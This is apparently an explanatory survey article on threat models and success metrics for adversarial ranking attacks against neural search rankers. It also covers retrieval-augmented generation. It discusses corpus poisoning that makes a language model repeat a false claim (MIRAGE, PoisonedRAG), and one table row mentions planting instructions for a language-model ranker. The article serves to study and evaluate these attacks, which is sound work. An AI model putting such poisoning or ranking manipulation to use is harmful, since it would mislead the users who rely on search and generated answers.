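# Threat models for manipulating ranked retrieval: what the attacker wants, knows and can do

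## How documents are ranked, and what a threat model states

A search system takes a query, compares it with the documents in a collection and returns some of them in order, best match first. Web search, shop search boxes, library catalogues and the retrieval step that supplies a chatbot with source texts all work this way. Readers seldom look far down the list, so a place near the top is worth money or influence, and some people try to get their documents there by means other than writing a better answer. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search, call this an adversarial ranking attack. They describe the attacker with a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants from the order, what they know and can change, and which limits they have to respect.

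Most definitions of a successful attack are statements about positions in the list, so the list comes first.

### Scores, candidates and rerankers

A *scoring function* $f(q, d)$ estimates, as a number, how relevant a document $d$ is to a query $q$. Sorting the documents by this score, highest first, produces the *ranked list*. Because the score is only an estimate, an attacker can add or change text to raise it without making the document more useful to the person who typed the query. This is a ranking attack.

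The most accurate scoring functions are neural networks, but running a large one over millions of documents for every query would take far too long. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell et al., 2020) describes the common solution, in which a fast "phase 1" ranker fetches the top candidates and the full model reorders only those in "phase 2". The fast ranker is often BM25, a formula from the 1990s that gives a document credit for each query word it contains, with more credit for rarer words. In experiments on short passages, the first ranker usually returns 1,000 candidates. The model that reorders them is called the *reranker*, and it improves the results considerably. In the 2019 passage task, the best system built on a pretrained language model beat the best traditional one by 37.4% on a standard measure of the first ten results.

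Because of this split, an attacker's document must first enter the candidate set and then rank well within it. BM25 matches exact words, so every candidate contains at least one word of the query, as *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) points out. A document with none of those words never reaches the reranker, whatever score it would have received there. *Learning-to-Rank with BERT in TF-Ranking* (2020) likewise notes that a reranker cannot recover a relevant passage that BM25 left out of its 1,000 candidates. In their conference tutorial *Robust Information Retrieval*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call getting a document into the candidate set a retrieval attack and moving it up within the set a ranking attack.

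Published ranking attacks tend to start with documents that BM25 has already retrieved. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026), whose formal model is a good recent example, picks the documents to promote from the 1,000 that BM25 returned, edits them, and scores them again with the reranker. Its promotion rates therefore apply only to reranking (phase 2), and don't cover web pages that BM25 would not have retrieved for the query.

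### Embedding retrievers, cross-encoders and language models

An *embedding retriever*, or bi-encoder, encodes the query and each document separately as vectors (lists of numbers) and scores how well the two vectors match. The document vectors do not depend on the query, so the system can compute them in advance and search a huge collection quickly, though *Beyond Retrieval* (2025) notes that gaining this speed often reduces precision.

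A *cross-encoder* takes a query and a document together as one input. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019), an early and much-copied example, the network receives the query followed by one passage and outputs the probability that the passage is relevant. Because the network must run separately for every pair, cross-encoders normally appear only in the second stage, on a small set of candidates, as *RAGSmith* (2025) explains.

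A *language-model reranker* is a large language model prompted with the query and one or more candidates. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, sort these rerankers into pointwise methods (score each document alone), pairwise methods (pick the better of two) and listwise methods (output a whole order at once). They rate listwise methods as highly sensitive to the input order of the candidates. A listwise reranker has no fixed $f(q, d)$, so definitions that assume one are hard to apply to it.

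All three kinds turn up in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where a system retrieves documents for a question and places the top few in the prompt of a language model, which uses them to write the answer. The user may never see the ranked list. The attacker then cares about the cutoff, the number of passages the system gives the model, because a document one place below it has no influence on the answer.

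### The test collections

Nearly all the results in this literature come from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of 8.8 million passages, with more than 500,000 training queries and 6,980 development queries. *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019) reports that the queries were sampled from Bing search logs and that human assessors marked passages that answered them. Each query has one marked passage on average. An unmarked passage may still be a good answer, because the assessors chose from only ten candidates per query.

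The Deep Learning track at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, reuses the MS MARCO passages with more thorough labels from assessors at the US standards institute NIST. In 2019 the organisers gave out 200 test queries, and NIST judged results for 43 of them on a four-point scale, according to Craswell and colleagues. The *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) reports 54 judged passage queries for the 2020 edition.

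Bigdeli and colleagues nonetheless attack all 200 queries from each year. They can do this because measuring a promotion requires only the document's position before and after the edit, not a relevance label. The promotion rate therefore doesn't show whether the promoted documents were bad answers. With so few marked passages per query, a passage at position 60 may be a decent answer, and promoting it does less harm than the word "attack" implies. This concern mostly disappears for documents at the very bottom of the 1,000.

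### Rank, worked on five documents

Bigdeli and colleagues define the rank of a document as the number of candidates that score strictly higher:

$$\mathrm{Rank}(q,d)=\sum_{d'\in D_q}\mathbb{1}\big[f(q,d')>f(q,d)\big]$$

Here $D_q$ is the set of candidates for the query, and the $\mathbb{1}$ term equals 1 when the inequality in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. As an example, five documents have invented scores, two of which are equal. Document E's author edits it, raising its score from 2.2 to 8.0.

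| Document | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 | 0 |
| B | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 | 2 |
| C | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 | 2 |
| D | 5.0 | 3 | 5.0 | 4 |
| E | 2.2 | 4 | 8.0 | 1 |

Before the edit, no document outscores A, so A has rank 0. Only A outscores B and C, so they share rank 1, and no document has rank 2. After the edit, E ranks just below A. B, C and D each drop one place, although nobody edited them and their scores did not change.

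The formula counts ranks from zero. The same paper defines success as $\mathrm{Rank}(q, d) \le k$ for a chosen threshold $k$, and uses $k = 10$ for promotion into the top ten. Without ties, eleven documents meet this condition, with ranks 0 to 10. With ties there can be more. Selecting the first ten places requires either $\mathrm{Rank}(q, d) \le 9$ or adding one to the formula. Elsewhere the paper numbers positions from one. Its hardest targets, the five lowest of 1,000 candidates, are at "positions 996–1000", while the largest value the formula can give for 1,000 candidates is 999.

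The choice of convention matters little. The average number of places gained is the same under either one, because the extra one cancels when the two ranks are subtracted. Only a document that ends up exactly in eleventh place counts as a failure under one convention and a success under the other, so top-ten rates from papers with different conventions measure slightly different things.

The formula favours the attacker when scores tie, because it counts only strictly higher scores and so gives every tied document the best place in its group. If the edit had brought E only to 7.4, E would have rank 1, level with B and C, without overtaking either. A results page has to show one item after another, so a reader might find E in second, third or fourth place. *EMPRA*, an earlier attack paper by Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), rules out ties by assuming that scores strictly decrease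 down the list.

Whether that assumption is safe depends on the ranker's numerical precision. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, ran rerankers and embedding models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory but rounds many distinct scores to the same value. For one small reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, the measured quality of the first ten results could vary by 25.59 points out of 100, depending only on how the software ordered tied documents. Doing just the last scoring step in 32 bits cut the range to 1.13 points, and using 32 bits throughout cut it to zero.

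Evaluation software has to put tied documents in some order, and the rule is often arbitrary. The standard TREC scoring program breaks ties by document identifier, according to *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024). The problem is worse with short texts. *Repeatability Corner Cases in Document Ranking* (2018) reports that the organisers of a TREC track on tweets found large effects from tie-breaking because so many tweets had equal scores.

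Yang and colleagues measured search quality and ran no attacks, so we can only guess how much ties add to published promotion rates. They probably add almost nothing for a cross-encoder in 32-bit arithmetic. They could add substantially more for a ranker running in BF16, in which case a careful experimenter would also report the pessimistic rank, which counts the other documents that score at least as high.

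### From repeated keywords to neural rankers

Ranking manipulation is about as old as web search. In the mid-1990s, site owners loaded their pages with repeated or unrelated search terms, sometimes in text the same colour as the background, because search engines rewarded matching words. When engines began to treat links from other sites as a sign of quality, spammers built link farms, groups of sites created to link to one another. Search companies responded with filters and penalties, and Liu and colleagues now regard this older spam as easy to detect and a limited threat to neural rankers. Neural rankers score documents by learned similarity of meaning, so an attacker can look for fluent text that raises the score without repeating terms. *RobustMask* (2025) describes how early work assumed full access to the model's internals, while later work has moved to attackers who see only its outputs.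 The edits have also become larger, from swapped words and short trigger phrases to inserted sentences and, with large language models, rewritten documents. Liu and colleagues compared the vulnerability of eight rankers on ASRC, a small collection tailored to this kind of study. The neural model DSSM was the most vulnerable, followed by BERT, and plain BM25 was the least. The comparison used only 31 queries, so the results are only suggestive.

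### What a threat model has to state

The standard account of threat models comes from research on image classifiers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list three sets of assumptions about an attacker: goals, knowledge and capabilities. They include limits on the attacker under capabilities. For ranking, it helps to list these limits separately, as constraints, because an attacker may be able to do something that would defeat the purpose of the attack. For example, the owner of a web page can replace all of its text with an encyclopedia article. The page might then rank well, but it would no longer contain the advertisement it was meant to carry.

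The threat model of Bigdeli and colleagues has all four parts:

- **Objective:** bring one chosen document to rank $k$ or better for one given query.
- **Knowledge:** the attacker can submit queries and see the order of the results, but sees no scores and nothing of the model's internals.
- **Capabilities:** the attacker can add text to that one document before the search system indexes it, and cannot touch the ranker, the other documents or the queries people type.
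- **Constraints:** the original text (the payload) stays as it was, and the added text (the vector) has to be fluent, on topic and hard for readers and filters to notice.

Two papers might state threat models that differ on every point and still both call their results attacks on a neural ranker. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) would add the attacker's computing effort to the threat model, which seems right for attacks that need thousands of trial queries.

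Without these entries, the claim "this ranker is vulnerable" means little. An attacker with no constraints can replace a page with the best available answer to the query, and any good ranker will correctly put that page first. The claim "this ranker is robust" also means little, because whoever makes it can answer each counterexample by saying they had a different sort of attacker in mind. Carlini and colleagues argue that, for defences in general, a claim made without a threat model is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify.

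An attack's measured success can depend heavily on the objective, even when the ranker, documents and edits are the same. While building training data for their attack, Bigdeli and colleagues edited 5,000 documents from the bottom of the candidate lists, using feedback from the ranker and keeping the best edit for each. The edits improved the rank of 99.9% of these documents, but brought 49.4% into the top fifty and 29.1% into the top ten.

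Other objectives cannot be stated as a rank position. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) requires a harmful document to outscore every helpful document for the query. In the five-document example, document E, with a score of 8.0, fails this test if A is the only helpful document and passes if the helpful documents are B and C.

Defenders have to choose as well. Liu and colleagues call a ranker $f$ $\delta$-robust when adding a set of adversarial documents $D_{adv}$ to the test data $D_{test}$ changes a quality metric on the top $K$ results by at most $\delta$:

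$$\big|R_M(f; D_{test}, K)-R_M(f; D_{test}\cup D_{adv}, K)\big|\le\delta$$

The definition specifies the attack set, the metric $M$ and the tolerance exactly, which many robustness claims do not. But a ranker can satisfy it even when the attacker succeeds. Suppose the metric is reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, and the attacker's document reaches second place, directly below the only relevant passage. The metric is 1 both before and after the attack, so the ranker passes with $\delta = 0$ even if the attacker's goal was a place in the top ten.

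A defender should assume that the attacker knows a lot. As Carlini and colleagues note, a defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge of the model also holds against one with less, but the reverse does not follow. A successful attack, however, is stronger evidence that deployed systems are vulnerable when the attacker needed to know less.

Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack which exceeds a defence's stated limits may be useful research, but does not break the defence. For example, a search team might claim that its ranker withstands the addition of one sentence to one existing document. A critic who adds a hundred new documents to the collection may have found a worse problem, but has not disproved that claim.

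## What the attacker wants from the ranking

Nearly all papers on ranking attacks report a success rate, but they count different events as successes. The differences are easiest to see when every objective uses the same symbols: a query $q$, the target document $d$ before the edit and $d^{adv}$ after it, and the functions $f$ and $\mathrm{Rank}$ from the previous section.

### One document, one query

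The loosest objective is any improvement at all:

$$\mathrm{Rank}(q,d^{adv})<\mathrm{Rank}(q,d)$$

A document that climbs from position 1,000 to position 999 meets this condition. An attacker who wants readers needs the threshold condition from the previous section, with $k$ set to cover, say, the first page of results:

$$\mathrm{Rank}(q,d^{adv})\le k$$

If the document starts outside the top $k$, an edit that moves it into the top $k$ must improve its rank, but an edit can improve its rank without moving it that far. If the document starts inside the top $k$, it can still meet the top-$k$ condition after an edit that worsens its rank. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing targets from further down the list.

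Some attackers care about particular competitors more than about a position. The health-misinformation attack in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* is the example from the previous section. With $D_q^+$ for the set of helpful documents, its condition is:

$$f(q,d^{adv})>\max_{d\in D_q^+}f(q,d)$$

A harmful document can meet this condition without ranking in the top ten, or rank there without meeting it. If the best helpful document is at position 40, a harmful document at 39 succeeds, although hardly anyone will see either. The paper's main metric is also more lenient than its objective, because it averages the share of helpful documents that each harmful one outranks. With ten helpful documents per query, the average could be 90% even if no attack met the condition, because each harmful document could outrank only nine of the ten.

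Demotion turns the aim around. The attacker wants a rival's document to fall, for example until $\mathrm{Rank}(q,d^{adv})>k$. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, treat promotion and demotion as one optimisation problem with opposite signs. For demotion they search for a few words or word pieces $x$ that minimise the score:

$$\arg\min_x f(q,d\odot x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for adding $x$ to the document or replacing existing words with it. For promotion, the attacker maximises the same score. The victim model was a BERT ranker whose gradients the attacker could compute. For each query, the attacker tried to demote documents from the upper half of a 100-document candidate list and promote documents from the lower half. On short MS MARCO passages, three added words were enough, on average, to lift a passage from the lower half into the top three or to drop one from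 the upper half to between positions 94 and 100. About half of the words that the search chose for promotion came from the query, so part of the effect is ordinary keyword matching.

Promotion and demotion require different powers, even though they look symmetrical in the formula. Wang and colleagues demote a document by changing its text, but the owner of one web page usually can't change a competitor's. That owner can only push the competitor down by promoting other documents above it, each of which moves it down one place. Removing the top result from the first ten therefore takes ten successful promotions. The demotion results are good evidence that the ranker is fragile, but much weaker evidence that a rival could exploit the weakness.

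The paper measures both directions with a normalised rank shift, where $\Pi_d$ and $\Pi_{\hat d}$ are the positions before and after the edit and $|\Pi|$ is the length of the list:

$$\mathrm{NRS}=\frac{|\Pi_d-\Pi_{\hat d}|}{|\Pi|-\Pi_d}$$

A document that falls from position 10 to position 55 in a list of 100 scores 45/90, or 0.5. As printed, the formula suits only demotion, because the denominator is the number of positions below the document. A document that rose from 90 to 1 would score 8.9. For promotion, the denominator should be the number of positions above the document, $\Pi_d-1$. The formula also takes the absolute value of the change, so a promotion attempt that lowered the document's rank would raise the average.

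### Four metrics and two sets of targets

For each attack, Bigdeli and colleagues report four metrics that are more or less standard in this literature. The sums below run over $N$ target documents, each paired with its query.

| Metric | Formula | Objective it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{Rank}(q,d^{adv})<\mathrm{Rank}(q,d)]$ | Any improvement |
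| Top-10 rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{Rank}(q,d^{adv})\le 10]$ | Entry into the top ten |
| Top-50 rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{Rank}(q,d^{adv})\le 50]$ | Entry into the top fifty |
| Average boost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum\big(\mathrm{Rank}(q,d)-\mathrm{Rank}(q,d^{adv})\big)$ | Distance climbed, with no threshold |

A target's starting position matters as much as the metric, so the paper uses two sets of target documents. *Easy-5* contains five documents per query from positions 51 to 100, one drawn at random from each band of ten. *Hard-5* contains the five documents at positions 996 to 1,000. An Easy-5 document can gain about 75 places on average by reaching the top, and a Hard-5 document about 997. An Easy-5 document at position 51 needs to rise only one place to enter the top fifty.

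The positions come from the paper's primary victim model, a small cross-encoder called MiniLM, and the labels hold only for that model. When Bigdeli and colleagues tested the same Easy-5 documents on another cross-encoder, their best attack raised them by an average of 113.5 places. A document that starts in the top 100 can't rise that far, so many of the "easy" targets must have started much lower on the second ranker.

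### How far the metrics come apart

The next table gives the results against the primary victim model on MS MARCO queries. PRADA swaps words for synonyms. PAT and Brittle-BERT (Wang and colleagues) put a short string of trigger words at the start of the document. IDEM and EMPRA insert generated sentences, and AttChain has a language model rewrite the text in steps. The table shows the stronger version of CRAFT, the paper's own attack. All figures except the boosts are percentages.

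| Attack | Easy-5 improved | Hard-5 improved | Easy-5 top 10 | Hard-5 top 10 | Easy-5 top 50 | Hard-5 top 50 | Easy-5 boost | Hard-5 boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 59.8 | 74.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 75.5 |
| PAT | 46.8 | 80.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 17.2 | 0.4 | −3.3 | 79.6 |
| Brittle-BERT | 76.3 | 99.7 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 22.6 | 744.5 |
| IDEM | 97.3 | 99.8 | 32.1 | 8.3 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 49.3 | 780.8 |
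| EMPRA | 99.4 | 99.3 | 43.5 | 10.7 | 93.4 | 40.8 | 57.6 | 828.5 |
| AttChain | 92.1 | 99.8 | 34.5 | 12.2 | 83.9 | 42.4 | 47.9 | 855.2 |
| CRAFT | 99.4 | 100.0 | 44.5 | 22.2 | 95.8 | 70.5 | 59.7 | 940.5 |

The test set has 200 queries, so each group contains 1,000 documents. PRADA improved the rank of about 598 Easy-5 documents and brought about 12 of them into the top ten. It improved the rank of about 743 Hard-5 documents, but none reached even the top fifty. Reporting a 74.3% success rate on these hardest targets would be truthful, but it would mislead a reader who took "success" to mean visibility.

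PRADA and PAT have higher attack success rates on the hard targets than on the easy ones, probably because the five lowest of 1,000 candidates match the query so badly that almost any change raises their score a little. Average boost is also skewed toward the hard targets, because a document at position 1,000 cannot fall, whereas one at position 60 can lose more than 900 places. PAT improved 46.8% of the Easy-5 documents, but its average boost on them is −3.3 because the documents that fell lost more places in total than the others gained. On the hard targets, where such losses are nearly impossible, its average boost is 79.6.

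On Hard-5, the success rate also stops distinguishing between attacks. Five of the seven improve the rank of at least 99% of the documents, but their top-10 rates range from 4.2% to 22.2%. The order of the attacks can depend on the metric. On Easy-5, IDEM beats AttChain on success rate, top-50 rate and average boost, but AttChain has the higher top-10 rate. The gap is small, and this evidence is too weak to call either attack better.

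Average boost is the figure most likely to mislead, because the numbers are so large. Brittle-BERT lifts Hard-5 documents by 744.5 places on average, from about position 998 to about 254. With ten results to a page, they move from page 100 to page 26, which very few people will notice. The average also doesn't show how the gains are spread. Suppose one attack moves ten documents from position 1,000 to position 100, and another moves one of the ten to position 1 and leaves the rest where they were. The first has a much higher average boost (900 against 99.9), but only the second puts a document in front of readers (a top-10 rate of 10% against zero). CRAFT shows the same pattern in real data, where its average boost is almost sixteen times as large on Hard-5 as on Easy-5 but its top-10 rate is half as high.

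A large boost can help the attacker even if the document stays well below the top results. In a search system with several stages, a document that climbs from position 600 to position 80 may enter the set that the next model reorders, and that model may rank it higher. The relevant threshold is then the size of that set, and the useful metric is the share of documents that enter it.

The MS MARCO percentages are all probably low, because the test set contains a disproportionate share of queries that were hard to attack. Bigdeli and colleagues tried to produce large promotions for 1,000 queries to use as training data. They succeeded for 875 and trained on 800 of those. The test set combined the remaining 75 with all 125 queries for which the attempt had failed, so the failures make up 62.5% of the test set but only 12.5% of the original sample. On the TREC queries from 2019 and 2020, which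 were not filtered this way, CRAFT brought 79.5% and 79.7% of Easy-5 documents into the top ten, compared with 44.5% on MS MARCO. On Hard-5, the TREC rates were 56.9% and 53.8%. The filter may not explain the whole gap, since the TREC queries may also be easier. Comparisons between attacks are less affected, because all the attacks were tested on the same queries.

### Many queries at once

A shoe shop wants to appear for "shoes for running", "hiking shoe" and every other way of asking for its goods. With this example, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, introduce an objective for a whole group $Q$ of queries on one topic. A single edit to a single document succeeds at level $\alpha$ if it improves the rank for at least that share of the group:

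$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Rank}(q,d^{adv})<\mathrm{Rank}(q,d)\big]\ge\alpha$$

The edited document must also stay sufficiently similar to the original. The corresponding metric, QSR@$a$, is the percentage of documents whose rank improves for at least $a$% of the queries. It covers many queries but requires only the loosest objective for each, any improvement in rank.

To test this, the researchers built 200 groups of 20 similar queries from MS MARCO and a log of search clicks. For each group, they picked ten documents whose average position across the queries was between 95 and 100. Their strongest attack raised every document for at least half of its queries, and 48.6% of the documents for all 20. But the average boost was 36.7 places, leaving a typical document at around position 60, and the top-10 rate was only 6.5%. The shoe shop would rank higher for all its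 queries but still miss the top 10 for most of them.

Group size also affects these figures. On a second collection, with about six queries per group, 70.0% of the documents improved for every query. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the smaller groups, and arithmetic supports this explanation. If an edit had an independent 95% chance of improving the rank for each query, it would improve all of six queries 74% of the time and all of twenty only 36% of the time. A success rate "for the whole topic" should therefore be reported with the number of queries.

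One baseline used keyword spam, among the oldest tricks in web search, by adding a few random words from the group's queries to the start of the document. Its top-10 rate was 4.3%, well above PAT's 1.3% and not far below the new attack's rate. The neural ranker itself had little defence against keyword spam, though Liu and colleagues note that spam filters can catch it.

The attacker may also want the position to last. In one of the paper's dynamic settings, the search engine treats any document that climbs more than 20 places as suspicious and keeps training its ranker with these documents as negative examples. After four rounds, the strongest attack's top-10 rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, although 80.5% of the documents still moved up for at least half of their queries. The formulas above don't include time, so they describe only the document's position when it is measured.

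The workload-wide attack of Wang and colleagues, which they call global, sounds like a larger version of the topic attack but differs in what stays fixed. They look for one string of words that works for every query in the set, each time added to a different document:

$$\arg\min_x\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,d)}\big[f(q,d\odot x)\big]$$

This is the demotion version, and promotion again reverses the sign. Such a string would suit an optimisation firm selling the same trick to many clients. The shoe shop needs one page to rank for many queries, which a good global string would not guarantee.

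The global attack was weaker than the attack on single queries, as one would expect, since it cannot tailor its words to each query. The researchers may also have underestimated it, because their search for shared words evidently missed some better ones. When they added the five words that their single-query attacks had chosen most often for demotion to all the top-ranked documents in a set of web pages, the documents fell by 83 places on average, compared with 79 for the words that the global search had found.

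### Making the results worse in general

A vandal, or a competitor of the search engine itself, may not care which document rises. Bigdeli and colleagues separate attacks that promote a chosen document from attacks that degrade retrieval overall, often by adding meaningless text to the collection. With the notation of the robustness definition in the previous section, the second kind of attacker looks for documents $D_{adv}$ that cause the largest loss of quality:

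$$\max_{D_{adv}}\;\big[R_M(f;D_{test},K)-R_M(f;D_{test}\cup D_{adv},K)\big]$$

As the previous section showed, a successful promotion can leave such a metric unchanged, and averaging over queries hides it further. If an attacker fills the whole first page with advertisements for one query out of 200, the average of a metric that runs from 0 to 1 falls by at most 0.005. An engineer would take that for noise. Flooding the results with gibberish can ruin the average without promoting anything an attacker would want promoted.

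Bigdeli and colleagues call the degrading kind of attack "corpus poisoning". Here, as in most work on retrieval-augmented generation, the term means any attack that inserts new documents, whatever its purpose.

### Retrieval and answer together

In retrieval-augmented generation, a place among the $k$ retrieved passages is only half of what the attacker needs. The language model then has to repeat the document's claim. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, write the objective as the expected value of a product:

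$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathbb{1}[d^{adv}\in R_k(q)]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer supports the false claim}]\Big]$$

Here $R_k(q)$ is the set of retrieved passages. The product is 1 only when both events occur for the same question. The probability that both occur is the retrieval rate times the rate of false answers *among questions for which the system retrieved the document*. If the second rate covered all questions, multiplying would count retrieval failures twice.

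The experiments ran 1,000 trials per dataset. Each trial added one poisoned document to the collection and asked one question that the attack had not seen. On biomedical texts, the retriever placed the document in its top five in 75.70% of trials, and a second language model judged 78.34% of the answers to support the false claim. The second figure must cover only trials in which the document was retrieved, because the paper leaves it undefined for the others. The decimals confirm this, since 593 out of 757 is 78.34% and no whole number out of 1,000 gives that percentage. The attack therefore achieved its full objective in 59.3% of trials.

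The table combines the two rates for five experiments on the biomedical texts. In the first three, the attacker wants to falsify one fact. In the last two, the attacker has to use a single document to falsify many facts from a longer source. CorpusPoisoning is an older attack that optimises only for retrieval.

| Attack and task | Passages retrieved | Retrieved (%) | False answer if retrieved (%) | Both (%) |
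|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, one fact | 5 | 75.7 | 78.3 | 59.3 |
| MIRAGE, one fact | 10 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 58.5 |
| MIRAGE, one fact | 20 | 95.1 | 62.8 | 59.7 |
| CorpusPoisoning, many facts | 5 | 48.9 | 14.9 | 7.3 |
| MIRAGE, many facts | 5 | 40.2 | 46.8 | 18.8 |

On the task with many facts, the attack with the better retrieval rate has a much worse overall result, so judging the attacks by a ranking metric alone would favor the less effective one.

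The first three rows bear on a possible defence, which is to retrieve more passages. Chen and colleagues report that this weakens attacks because the extra passages dilute the poisoned one. The rate of false answers falls from 78.3% to 62.8%, but the retriever also picks up the poisoned document more often, so a user would meet the false claim about as often with twenty passages as with five.

The formula uses only the answer given after the attack, so a trial counts as a success even if the language model would have made the false claim anyway. To show that the document changed the answer, an experimenter would have to ask the same question without the document and subtract the cases in which the claim appears both times. Such cases should be rare when the attacker invented the claim.

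*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they corrupt the answer, make the system refuse or fail to answer, or extract private documents from the collection. For a refusal attack, the second factor in the product becomes the probability that the system gives no useful answer. Extraction attacks don't promote a document, so they aren't ranking manipulation. The survey also separates attacks on queries fixed in advance from attacks that aim at an overall effect on future queries or at records unknown beforehand. It puts 31 of 64 attack papers in the second group.

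Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the strength of attacks by their headline figures. For example, PoisonedRAG succeeds 97% of the time on one dataset when the attacker knows the query and inserts five passages for it. Topic-FlipRAG scores 0.49 for shifting the stance of answers across a topic without knowing the exact questions. The first number is a share of wrong answers and the second measures a change in stance, so they don't show that PoisonedRAG is twice as strong.

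## The payload and the vector

A high rank is worth something to an attacker only if the promoted document still contains what they want people to read. Bigdeli and colleagues therefore divide the altered document into two parts. The *payload* is the target document, whose content the attacker wants to deliver to the user. The *vector* is the text that the attacker inserts to raise the payload's rank. With $d$ for the payload and $v$ for the vector, the altered document is:

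$$d^{adv}=d\oplus v$$

Here $\oplus$ stands for insertion. If the owner of a page that sells a fake cure for back pain adds a fluent sentence about posture and office chairs, the sales page is the payload and the new sentence is the vector. (This vector is a piece of text, unrelated to the lists of numbers that embedding retrievers compare.)

The formula leaves out where the new text goes, which matters to readers as well as to the ranker. In the training data of Bigdeli and colleagues, the most effective position was the very beginning for 3,134 of the 5,000 Easy-5 documents and 3,281 of the 5,000 Hard-5 documents, so a reader would see the vector before the payload. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) describes an attack on embedding retrievers that instead puts the attacker's message first, because early text influences readers more, and the ranking text after it.

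Both terms come from older fields. In computer networking, the payload is the message itself, as opposed to the addressing information sent with it. In malware, it is the part that does the damage, such as code that encrypts the victim's files. In computer security generally, an attack vector is the route an attacker uses to get in, such as a phishing email or a flaw in unpatched software. By that usage, the vector of a ranking attack would be the attacker's ability to edit a page or add one to the collection. "Blocking the vector" would then mean controlling who can add text, whereas for Bigdeli and colleagues it would mean detecting the inserted sentence.

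The two usages also differ in which part contains the other. Malware often arrives inside a harmless-looking file, so the vector contains the payload. In the ranking definition, the payload is the document that the attacker wants to spread, and the vector is a harmless-looking sentence inside it.

Bigdeli and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether the payload can change. Their stated objective allows minor changes that preserve the core intent, but their list of capabilities requires the original text to stay exactly the same. Under the stricter requirement, deleting $v$ recovers $d$. In other attacks, the payload and the vector are harder to separate.

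### Kinds of edit by size

Bigdeli and colleagues sort the attacks compared in the previous section by the size of the edit, from single words and short trigger strings to whole sentences and longer stretches of the document. The table shows the average change each attack made to the Easy-5 documents on MS MARCO. A token is a word or a piece of one. The last column counts all insertions, deletions and replacements.

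| Kind of edit | Attack | Tokens added | Tokens changed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | PRADA | 0.1 | 13.1 |
| Trigger | PAT | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Trigger | Brittle-BERT | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Sentence | IDEM | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Sentence | CRAFT | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Sentence | EMPRA | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Document | AttChain | 22.4 | 38.8 |

If an attack changed as many tokens as it added, it only inserted text. PRADA changed about 13 tokens while adding almost none, so it must have overwritten parts of the original. AttChain both inserted and overwrote text.

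"Size" is a slightly misleading name for this classification, because Brittle-BERT's triggers and IDEM's sentences are equally long and differ in that IDEM's are meant to be fluent. In the earlier EMPRA paper, Bigdeli and colleagues used three categories (word-level, trigger-based and prompt-based) and put IDEM in the last, because a prompted language model writes its sentences. That scheme mixes the form of an edit with how the attacker produced it.

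### Where the distinction holds and where it fails

The division into payload and vector suits an inserted sentence well. The next table applies it to five other cases and to demotion.

| Case | Can the two parts be separated? | Is there a payload? |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Scattered word substitutions | No | Yes, as a message |
| Full rewrite | No | Only if the message survives |
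| Document written from scratch | Depends on how the attacker builds it | Usually |
| Meaningless passage that displaces good results | There is only a vector | No |
| Instruction to a language-model ranker | Yes | Yes, if the document has other content |
| Demotion of a rival's document | Yes, if the attacker only adds text | No |

Whether an inserted sentence is the payload or the vector depends on what the attacker is trying to deliver, which the edit alone doesn't show. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) describes an attack that inserts arbitrary sentences into a passage that already ranks high. Here the inserted sentence, for example an advertisement, is the payload, and the passage around it is the vector because it earns the rank. This attacker can change the passage freely as long as it keeps its rank, whereas the seller of the fake cure has to protect the original text.

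*Scattered word substitutions* leave no piece of text that one could call the vector. PRADA replaces up to 20 important words per document, and deleting the replacements would leave gaps, not the original. One could call the list of replacements the vector, but that is a record of the edits and not something a reader sees on the page. The payload still exists as a message, because the sales page recommends the same cure after "pain" has become "ache". For such edits the threat model in the EMPRA paper works better. It does not split the document, and only requires the core content of the two versions to be similar enough:

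$$\mathrm{CoreSim}(d,d^{adv})\ge\lambda$$

The threshold $\lambda$ is the minimum similarity the attacker will accept. The condition applies to any edit, but it is only as reliable as the similarity measure it uses.

A *full rewrite* must meet the same condition and is more likely to fail it. AttChain rewrites a document using higher-ranked competitors as examples, and Bigdeli and colleagues warn that this can change the document's stance as well as its wording. If a seller's page no longer recommends the cure, ranking higher doesn't help the seller promote it.

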